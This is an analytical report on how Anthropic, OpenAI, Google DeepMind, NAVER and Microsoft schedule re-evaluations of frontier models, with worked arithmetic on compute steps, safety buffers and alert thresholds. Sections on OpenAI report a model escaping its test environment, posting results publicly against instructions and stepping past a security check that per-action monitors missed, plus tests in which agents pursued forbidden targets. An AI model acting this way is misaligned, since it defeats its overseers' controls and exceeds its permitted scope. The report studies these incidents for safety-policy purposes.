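Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six for reasons of testing quality, but it moved to Risk Reports for broader reasons. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but evaluations could not show for certain whether the models had crossed them.

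Biology was the company's main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had become available before the trial ended. In the meantime, the company applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

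That precaution reduces the need to test again. A developer that already treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold does not rely on a finding that the model is below it, so better elicitation cannot overturn the decision. The developer still needs to check whether the safeguards work. This argument applies only to models that have the stronger safeguards, and only to thresholds that those safeguards address.

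The complaint about slow trials is also weaker for unchanged models. A year-long laboratory study may reveal little about the newest model by the time it ends, but it still describes the model that the researchers used, and the result is useful if that model is still on sale. Older models are therefore still worth testing, even if some tests are too slow to repeat every three months.

Automated AI research was similarly difficult to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, which was the relevant threshold at the time. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The date of the last test is a poor guide to how reliable such a finding is, and a written argument that outsiders can criticise may be more useful than another score.

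Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to measurement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. By 2026 Anthropic thought that one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most dangerous levels, and that governments were acting slowly. Version 3.0 therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally. This affects what a retest can achieve, since under version 2.0 Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it.

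In July, Anthropic defended the new coverage date on practical grounds. It wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, which it found hard to do while also adding very recent changes at short notice. Mowshowitz objected that the August report described the situation on 15 July. He thought a lag of up to a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but was "quite a while" by 2026. The objection is stronger for new models than for old ones, because a month adds little to the age of a two-year-old finding. The greater risk with an old finding is that nobody has looked at it since it was made.

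### Compute steps converted into months

To compare a compute step with a date on the calendar, one needs to know how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor g each year, a step of size k takes

12 × log k ÷ log g months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. For a developer whose training runs stay the same size, g is therefore about 6. If the runs also grow, g is larger and each step takes less time. The table gives results for the fourfold step in Anthropic's earlier policy, the twofold step that OpenAI once used and the sixfold step in Google DeepMind's early framework.

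| Growth in effective compute | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year (better algorithms only) | 4.6 months | 9.3 months | 12 months |
| Ninefold a year | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 18-fold a year (sixfold from algorithms, threefold from larger runs) | 2.9 months | 5.8 months | 7.4 months |
| 81-fold a year | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

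The ninefold and 81-fold rates come from an illustration in version 3.4. Anthropic supposes that compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, for ninefold growth combined. If AI then doubled the rate of progress, one year would bring as much progress as two had before, or 81-fold growth. Anthropic would count such a doubling as crossing its threshold for automated research if automation was plausibly a substantial cause.

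At most of these rates, Anthropic's calendar trigger would have required a test before its compute trigger did. Effective compute quadruples in less than six months only if it grows more than 16-fold a year, and in less than three months only if it grows more than 256-fold a year. But developers do not add compute smoothly. A single large training run can end with far more than four times the effective compute of the last model tested, and version 1.0's compute trigger would then require a test during the run, whatever the date.

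Six months between Risk Reports is not obviously too long by the old standard of a fourfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grew sixfold a year, it would grow about 2.4-fold in six months, and at ninefold a year it would grow threefold. At 81-fold a year, it would grow ninefold between reports, and Anthropic would have to rely on its separate analyses of new models.

METR's measurements suggest a similar pace. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the time horizons of new models, mostly on software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. Over six months that is growth by a factor of

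2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2.

If the best model at the time of one report can do tasks that take a person 10 hours, the best model six months later would be able to do tasks that take a person about 32 hours, an increase by a factor of about 3.2. Over the three-month interval in version 1.0, the factor would be about 1.8.

All these rates describe new models, not models with fixed weights. A sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency means that a developer can train an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, but it does not improve a finished model. Better elicitation has helped finished models very little on some tasks and a great deal on others, so a developer that bases its retesting interval on the pace of new releases may retest some old findings too often and others far too late.

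## OpenAI: from doublings of compute to a six-monthly decision

OpenAI's first safety policy called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The company dropped this in April 2025 and now tests mainly when it releases a model or changes how people can use one. Since May 2026 it has also promised to decide every six months whether to update the risk assessments of its most capable models. Like Anthropic, it has no deadline for running new tests on an older model.

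### Testing whenever compute more than doubled

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It promised to run its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough".

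The doubling was therefore one example within a broader promise. OpenAI did not say which model or test to count from. If compute grew at a steady rate, testing at every doubling would have required tests twice as often as Anthropic's fourfold step.

The broader promise could also cover finished weights, since OpenAI included testing after training and a better scaffold can change what a model can do. But a company has to track new methods to know how often to test. OpenAI gave that work to its Preparedness team, which had to report to the company's leadership and board every month unless they changed the schedule.

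In one of the policy's hypothetical examples, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique and forecasts that, with it, a model still in training will reach the critical level in hacking within six months. The team asks for an urgent review, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has adequate protections. So OpenAI already treated better elicitation as a reason to act in 2023. However, the team applies the technique only to the model in training. The example does not mention testing models that customers were already using, though the technique might work on those too.

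OpenAI also promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post about the policy's second version, alleges that OpenAI ignored both this promise and its promise to have independent auditors check its results. If that is right, OpenAI produced its findings from this period without this kind of fine-tuning, which was already a well-known method.

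### New deployments and changed conditions

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer ties testing to doublings of compute. A plausible reason is that this rule no longer suited the way models were improving. OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often as a result.

The new version covers three areas (biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement) and has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing report on its safeguards already deals with the risk. It gives four examples:

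- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- a minor update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

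The rule on changed conditions can require a new test even if the weights are the same. OpenAI adjusts its elicitation to the access it expects people to have. Its example is fine-tuning a model during testing if the weights will be released. A test of a closed model may therefore leave out fine-tuning. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune that model, the old result does not cover what they can do with fine-tuning.

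Releasing the weights is a bigger step because OpenAI cannot take them back, so a finding that the model is safe to release has to hold against methods that people invent years later. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can also use those methods, but the rule does not require a test in that case because a theft is not a deployment.

All four examples are things that OpenAI itself does. If an outside group publishes a better scaffold, OpenAI has neither deployed a new model nor changed the conditions of an old one. For such cases, it separately promises to monitor elicitation techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed", but sets no deadline. This could mean that OpenAI will rerun its tests on old models, or only that it will improve the tests for the next one. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

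OpenAI also applies some findings about a model to versions made from it. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, versions that it makes by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing that model ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. A mistake about the original model can therefore carry over to every version.

### Lower bounds and safety margins

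OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, but under its procedure it can treat the result as a ceiling. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a threshold score that would indicate a possible dangerous capability. If the model stays below those thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The committee can also ask for more thorough work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies.

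AI Lab Watch agrees that evaluations give a lower bound but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". It suggests adding a safety buffer to the score to allow for better elicitation or better tests. The model then passes only if

score + buffer < threshold.

AI Lab Watch adds that if a company is unwilling to delay a release, keeping such a buffer is better than rushing all its tests beforehand, which it says OpenAI has done.

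Choosing the buffer's size is difficult because measured gains vary widely. Suppose a model scores 31% on a set of hacking tasks and the threshold is 50%. METR's best scaffold added 8 points to GPT-4's score on mostly software tasks. A buffer of that size would put the model at 39%, and it would pass because it is still below the threshold. Palisade's improvements added 62 points to GPT-4o's score on school-level hacking challenges, and a buffer of that size would put the model at 93%, far above the threshold. The developer needs to know how much scores have risen on similar tasks, starting from a similarly good set-up.

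Any buffer also lasts only for a limited time, and version 2 includes neither a buffer nor a date for the next test.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed in May 2026, OpenAI repeats that its results are lower bounds and says that it now includes "appropriate safety margins", but does not give their size. As an example, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

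This partly answers the critics, because a company that takes precautions when in doubt does not need an exact upper bound. But someone still has to decide how much doubt justifies precautions and, for an older model, whether the doubt has grown since the last test.

OpenAI does set an upper bound on one source of error. Its models refuse to answer some questions in its biology tests, which lowers their scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reports a second score for its September 2026 model that counts every refusal as a correct answer:

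| Biology test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment raised Astra's score above the threshold on the test of hands-on knowledge. With three of the four scores above their thresholds, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High in biology. The adjusted scores are upper bounds only with respect to refusals. They do not account for how much a better scaffold or a longer attempt might improve the results.

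### Three reasons not to update a report

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements, including those in California and the European Union's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework remains its main policy on the most serious risks.

OpenAI records its risk assessment in a Model Report for each model that the newer document covers. If the model is subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's conclusion. OpenAI's examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident. It does not list a better scaffold built by an outside group, which could also undermine the conclusion.

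In any event, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its "most capable frontier models". It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under the Code.

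The effect of the condition about unchanged capabilities depends on what "capabilities" means. If it means whatever OpenAI has trained into the model, the capabilities of a model with fixed weights can never have "materially changed", and OpenAI would never have to update the report on such a model at the six-month point. If it means the best performance anyone can get from the weights, better elicitation can change it, so OpenAI needs some evidence about newer methods before it can say that nothing has changed.

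To get that evidence, OpenAI would have to test the model with the best current scaffold and a budget that attackers can now afford, rather than repeat the old test.

It would not need to repeat everything. A quicker check is to try the new method only on the tasks that the model failed last time, but the tester has to allow for luck. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. On average it solves 20 and fails 80. If it tries those 80 again in the same way, it will solve about 16, which could look like an improvement. The tester should therefore run both the old and new methods on the 80 tasks and compare the results.

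OpenAI has a suitable procedure for rechecking an old model. It says it "may from time to time" run light-touch evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. AISI's costs for hacking tests suggest such a check could be affordable. But OpenAI does not promise to run one before deciding that an old model's capabilities are unchanged.

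OpenAI could also use indirect evidence. If a new scaffold doesn't improve several similar models, it probably does little for this one. Monitoring customers' use may reveal an unexpected ability. However, OpenAI cannot monitor people who have stolen the weights, and its safeguards may block abilities that customers would otherwise reveal. Such evidence can justify leaving a report unchanged for a while, but it is weaker than a test.

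The exemption for a forthcoming release saves OpenAI from writing two reports within a few weeks. But the new report will cover a different model, and the old model may stay on sale. The release may also be delayed, as OpenAI's was in August 2026 when it postponed parts of the work on Astra. The exemption depends on the company's plan, and OpenAI does not say what happens to the postponed decision if the plan changes.

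The exemption for similarly safe or safer models may rely on an outdated finding about the reference model, which is a weakness of clearing any model by comparison.

Together these exemptions can leave a report unchanged for a year or more. Suppose OpenAI releases a model in January. In July it sees no material change, so it doesn't update the report. The following January it plans to release a stronger model within weeks, so it again makes no update. Once the stronger model is out, the older one may no longer count as one of the "most capable", and the six-monthly decision would then stop applying to it.

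When OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it must also write down the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. These should include better elicitation, which is foreseeable because OpenAI mentions it in the same document.

### Failures during long runs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reassessed a model because staff using it had seen it behave in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI had given limited internal access to the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

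Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment and then posted results publicly, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. In another, it took a series of steps to get past a security check. OpenAI's controls judged actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

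OpenAI suspended access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. On 20 July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

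OpenAI published no catch rates for this replay, and it acknowledges that the model might not attempt the same actions again. The company had also trained the model further, so the weights had changed by the time of the reassessment. The reassessment mainly concerned what the model tends to do rather than what it could do for a determined attacker. But the original problem resembles the one with short capability tests, since the model needed an hour to find the weakness.

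None of the triggers based on compute, a calendar or a published method would have detected these failures. OpenAI found them because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. OpenAI's November 2026 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's measures for internal use.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The next reassessment began with tests of Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations and advice from experts. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan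 and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, suspended internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

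A separate incident makes it harder to tell how much of the delay came from the tests. OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI later explained that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident. The finding about Astra added a requirement to monitor all of the model's work with tools. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

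OpenAI kept testing Astra over the following weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting known browser flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra again did very well, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led work, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

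OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, on the new set of flaws. Sol succeeded much less often than Astra and used far more tokens. OpenAI presented the comparison as a measure of Astra's progress and drew no new conclusion about Sol. Developers often need an older model as a baseline, so they could also use such runs to check whether their old findings about it still hold. For that check, they would need to give the older model its best available scaffold and a large budget.

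The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to test Sol again. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the incident and added tempting but forbidden targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

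OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, with tighter limits on advanced hacking work. A small group of testers got to use the model for that work first. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. The 27 days are one indication of how long a developer may need to put adequate safeguards in place after a worrying result. OpenAI had a head start, however, because it had been strengthening its protections against hacking since February. The public also could not use the model yet. If a retest of an older model had produced the same result, customers would have had access while OpenAI improved the safeguards.

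The finding also came before OpenAI had revised its policy. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework for this. This requirement would add checks during training, when the weights are changing.

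### The same model in an always-on agent

On 29 September, OpenAI put Astra into a new scaffold of its own when it introduced "dots", agents that run continuously, each with a cloud computer and a browser. Dots follow up on recurring work and often delegate parts of it to other agents. A new setting guides how long they keep working.

In an appendix to Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that it repeated several alignment tests, some with a simulated time budget of up to a year. On a set of difficult workplace tasks, severe misbehaviour was slightly rarer in dots (0.84%) than in Codex. OpenAI also confirmed that its safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and similar work in both products. In a new test, OpenAI gave an agent a series of tasks whose permitted scope often changed. When it increased the number of tasks in the middle of the series from five to ten, the share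 of runs with moderate overstepping rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

The appendix contains no new capability results. For biology and hacking, OpenAI refers to the tests it published on 3 September. This is reasonable for hacking, because Astra had already reached the highest level. But OpenAI had found Astra to be below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, and better elicitation could overturn either finding.

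OpenAI had warned in the original card that longer runs or different scaffolding might reveal abilities that its tests had missed. Less than four weeks later, dots offered customers both. In one of the four tests for the Critical level in biology, a model must predict how well altered virus shells will package genetic material. Astra scored 0.528, below the preliminary threshold of 0.600. OpenAI could have rerun that test inside dots to check whether its new scaffold raised the score to the threshold.

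## Google DeepMind, NAVER and Microsoft: compute steps, fixed intervals and material change

In 2024 Google DeepMind adopted numerical triggers much like Anthropic's but dropped them within nine months. It now reassesses a model mainly when a new version is materially more capable. Microsoft still promises to screen its most advanced models at least every six months, citing improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

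### Google DeepMind's sixfold step

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) introduced capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company planned "early warning evaluations" to find out whether a model was approaching one, and aimed to run them "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress".

This was an aim, whereas Anthropic had committed to its intervals. It is unclear whether the three-month interval applied to finished models. "Fine-tuning progress" could mean further training of the model in question, in which case the interval would no longer apply once training ended. It could also mean progress in fine-tuning methods generally, in which case the interval would still apply, because people can use new methods on old weights. Neither reading covers better prompts and scaffolds.

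Google DeepMind promised an "adequate safety buffer" to cover the time between tests, but gave no size for it. A sixfold step needs a larger buffer than Anthropic's fourfold step. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at effective compute D and the alarm goes off at D/6, as in Anthropic's first policy. In the worst case, a model is just below D/6 at one test, and the next comes at

6 × D/6 = D,

when the model is already dangerous. To leave the same room as Anthropic's rule, with the second test at 2D/3, the alarm would have to go off at D/9. The three-month trigger would usually have required a test sooner, since a sixfold step takes about five months even at the fastest growth rate considered earlier.

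These triggers may never have taken full effect. Google DeepMind planned to have the original framework in place by early 2025, and on 4 February 2025 it published a replacement, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, without the numbers. Under the new version, the company intended to test its "most powerful frontier models regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. An older model could therefore drop out of the regular tests once the company had built stronger ones.

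### From regular tests to material change

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, replaced "regularly" with a rule about new versions. Google would assess a new frontier model before releasing it to outsiders, and would repeat the assessment for a later version if that version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This duty lasted until Google retired the model or released a more capable one, so it could end while the older model was still on sale and had many customers.

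Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) drops that end point but adds a second condition. Google requires another full assessment only if the model version is materially more capable and Google believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Version 3.1 was still the newest in September, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

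| Version | When Google tests or assesses again | Limit on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | At every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | An aim, not a commitment |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Regularly, and after an exceptional increase in capabilities | Regular tests cover only the most powerful models |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | When a later version is materially more capable | Ends when Google retires the model or releases a more capable one |
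| 3.1 (April 2026) | When a later version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Both conditions must hold |

To apply the first condition, Google runs what it calls a material capability change assessment, typically after a new round of post-training. Google looks at the version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. To apply the second, it may run a lighter set of early warning evaluations to confirm that the version is still below the threshold.

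Google compares each version with the last fully assessed checkpoint, so small improvements add up. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, by contrast, the baseline can rise with each release.

The second condition avoids full assessments that would be unlikely to change a decision. If a new version's score on a dangerous skill rises from 20% to 25% and the threshold is 50%, Google could reasonably conclude that the model is still far enough below the threshold. But if the first test used poor elicitation, the model may be much closer to the threshold than its score suggests, and a light check with the same methods would repeat the mistake.

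Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Google has judged this correctly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, praises the framework for explaining more clearly how Google reassesses new versions. But it criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability, since Google does not specify when it will involve outside experts or what it will tell them.

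### Alert thresholds

An alert threshold is an alarm that Google sets slightly below a Critical Capability Level. It is meant to go off if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If scores rise at a steady rate, the alarm should be no higher than

critical level − rate of gain × (time to next assessment + time to respond).

The invented model from the first section has a critical level of 50% and gains 10 points every six months, and testing and responding take three months. The alarm should be at 35% if the next assessment is six months away, and at 25% if it is a year away.

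Google hasn't given an interval between assessments since version 1.0, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for its models. An unchanged model may never have another full assessment. If better elicitation keeps raising the model's best achievable score, any fixed margin between the alarm and the critical level will eventually be too small.

Google describes alert thresholds in version 3.1's glossary as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. A small margin might cover a gain like the one METR measured with GPT-4, but not the much larger one Palisade measured with GPT-4o. Google tries to reduce this problem by testing with scaffolds and inference compute suited to the systems people are likely to build with the model, but it has to guess in advance what those systems will look like.

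When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and makes a response plan. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, if the model was well below the critical level, the plan could include additional capability assessments. Version 3.1 instead mentions updating the alert threshold. That makes sense if the threshold was set too low, but raising it also removes a reason to evaluate the model again.

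Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm. Unlike an alert threshold, a tracked level is itself a reason for safeguards. The GovAI analysis points out that the tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain what these words mean in practice.

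### When only elicitation improves

If an outside group published a scaffold that doubled an old Gemini model's score on hacking tasks, Google's two-condition rule would not apply, because the model would have no new version. Even if Google used the scaffold in its own product, that would not clearly count as a new version. OpenAI's policy covers this case better, because adding major features to an existing model can require a new test.

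Google's closest equivalent to an elicitation trigger is a clause that has been in its framework since version 2.0. Google "may" run early warning evaluations more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. Better scaffolds could be part of that progress. But the clause does not require extra tests, and Google does not say how it measures the rate.

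Adjusting an alert threshold can be useful even without a new test. Suppose an old model scored 32% when the threshold was 35%. If Google lowers the threshold to 30% because elicitation is improving faster than expected, the recorded score is now above it. Google could find such models by searching its old results, which would take almost no effort. However, the framework doesn't require Google to apply a revised threshold to models it has already assessed.

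Other parts of version 3.1 apply mainly to models that have already reached a tracked or critical level. For these models, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and may consider "capability improvements after the risk assessment". It may also update the assessment if monitoring after release finds new information. The framework automatically accepts models below every level because they should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm. Google has promised the least follow-up for these models, although their safety depends most on the earlier finding that they were below every level.

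Google promises "periodic" assessments of the remaining risk in one case, once a model understands its situation and avoids basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google sets no interval for these assessments, which may consider the model's capabilities but do not have to include new capability tests.

Automated AI research differs from other dangerous capabilities because Google uses its models for that work every day. Google expects some outsiders to try far harder to elicit the other capabilities than it does in its tests, but does not expect anyone to try much harder to elicit AI research ability. It therefore also uses its own research progress as evidence of whether a model is near the threshold. If a better scaffold made an existing model much more useful to Google's researchers, they would probably notice without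 a scheduled test. Google has no similar everyday evidence about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### NAVER's quarterly tests

NAVER, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold increase. The increase is presumably in something like computing power, since a test score of 20% could not rise sixfold without passing 100%.

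The quarterly date will nearly always come first. For effective compute to grow sixfold in less than three months, it would have to grow more than

6⁴ = 1,296-fold a year.

The compute step is therefore useful mainly when a single training run produces a much larger jump. For a finished model, only the quarterly date can apply. If NAVER keeps to it, the next test will begin within three months of a new elicitation method appearing, about half the maximum wait under Microsoft's rule.

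A quarterly test may still miss the improvement if it repeats the old method. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company policies lists NAVER among the nine with rules on the timing of evaluations, but not among the seven that aim to elicit a model's full capabilities or the nine with capability thresholds. NAVER may use good elicitation in practice, but without a commitment to update its methods, quarterly tests could keep giving similar scores for the same weights. Without a threshold, it is also unclear what score should lead to stronger safeguards.

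### Microsoft's six-monthly screen

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which shares its title with OpenAI's later document, divides testing into two stages. The first, a leading-indicator assessment, uses general benchmarks to look for signs that a model may have dangerous abilities. The second, a deeper capability assessment, tests for those abilities directly.

The benchmarks cover six areas:

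- general reasoning;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- reasoning over long documents;
- spatial understanding;
- autonomy, planning and tool use;
- advanced software engineering.

Microsoft runs this screen during and after pretraining and again before release. It also promises to repeat the screen at least every six months, to track how much fine-tuning, tools and other post-training methods have improved a model's capabilities. This is the clearest trigger for retesting a model with unchanged weights in any of the company policies discussed so far. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy gave a similar reason for its three-month interval, but didn't make clear whether the interval applied to finished models. Microsoft's rule covers "models in scope", with no exception for models already on sale and no end date when a stronger model comes out.

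The screen can serve its purpose only if it uses current tools. But Microsoft's detailed promises about elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model and connecting it to the most helpful tools, appear only under the deeper assessment.

The deeper assessment follows if the screen shows "frontier capabilities". In 2025, Microsoft defined these as capabilities significantly beyond those of the best existing models in one of the six areas, or beyond them in most of the areas. This definition works well for new models, but an old model may become dangerous without meeting it.

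Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark at release, when the best model scores 52%. A year later, better tools raise the old model's score to 60%, but the best model now scores 68%. The old model is now more capable than any model was a year earlier, but it does not qualify for a deeper assessment because it is still behind the frontier. Microsoft could argue that the old model adds little risk when people can use a better one, but that argument is weak if the better model has strong safeguards and the old model does not.

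General benchmarks can also miss gains in a specific dangerous skill. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, larger token budgets kept raising scores on hacking tasks but barely changed them on a software engineering test. A screen based on the software engineering test could have missed the rise in hacking ability. Microsoft acknowledges that the benchmarks are only indicators, and intends to replace them with more direct tests as evaluations improve.

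Microsoft also has to keep changing the benchmarks. It accepts only those on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that models have nearly solved can't show much improvement. When Microsoft replaces a benchmark, the model's earlier score no longer provides a baseline. Microsoft would then need to run the model on the new benchmark with both the old and new tools to see how much the new tools had helped.

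### Microsoft's February 2026 revision

In its February 2026 revision, Microsoft kept the six-monthly screen but stopped repeating the deeper assessment on a fixed schedule.

| Rule | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the screen | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the deployed model's risk profile |
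| Models in scope | Those that Microsoft expects to have frontier capabilities, or pretrained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those covered by frontier AI laws, or that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned |
| Definition of "frontier capabilities" | Set relative to the best existing models | None |
| Discussion of how to improve the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

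Microsoft changed the schedule for deeper assessments "to align with emerging industry standards", according to its change log. Google and OpenAI had already moved towards reassessing models after important changes, and Anthropic dropped its fixed testing triggers in the same month. But matching other companies does not show that the longer gap between assessments is safe.

The change matters most for models near a threshold. A model that has had a deeper assessment has already shown frontier capabilities, and Microsoft may have rated it just below the level that requires stronger safeguards. Microsoft would have tested that model directly for dangerous abilities again within six months under the 2025 rule, but might run only the general benchmarks under the 2026 rule.

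A surprising result on those benchmarks could still lead to a deeper assessment. Microsoft's examples of a material change are allowing people to fine-tune the model and fine-tuning it significantly in a way that might affect a dangerous ability. The list is open-ended, so a large gain from a better scaffold could also count. But Microsoft doesn't say how many points a model must gain for the change to be material, and it no longer defines the frontier capabilities that are supposed to trigger a deeper assessment when the screen finds them.

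The new definition of substantial fine-tuning applies when Microsoft uses more than a third as much compute to fine-tune a model as its developer used to train the original. If Microsoft does not know the original training compute for another company's model, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations as the limit. The definition does not help with elicitation, because the fine-tuning that evaluators use for it takes far less compute, typically less than 1% of the original training compute in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

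It is hard to tell from Microsoft's public documents whether it has ever applied the six-monthly rule to an unchanged model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, for a reasoning model the company built from scratch, mentions neither stage of assessment and refers readers to a technical paper for the safety tests. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a move from assessments at a single point in time "toward continuous governance". It reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, but these took place before release, so they are not evidence of retesting.

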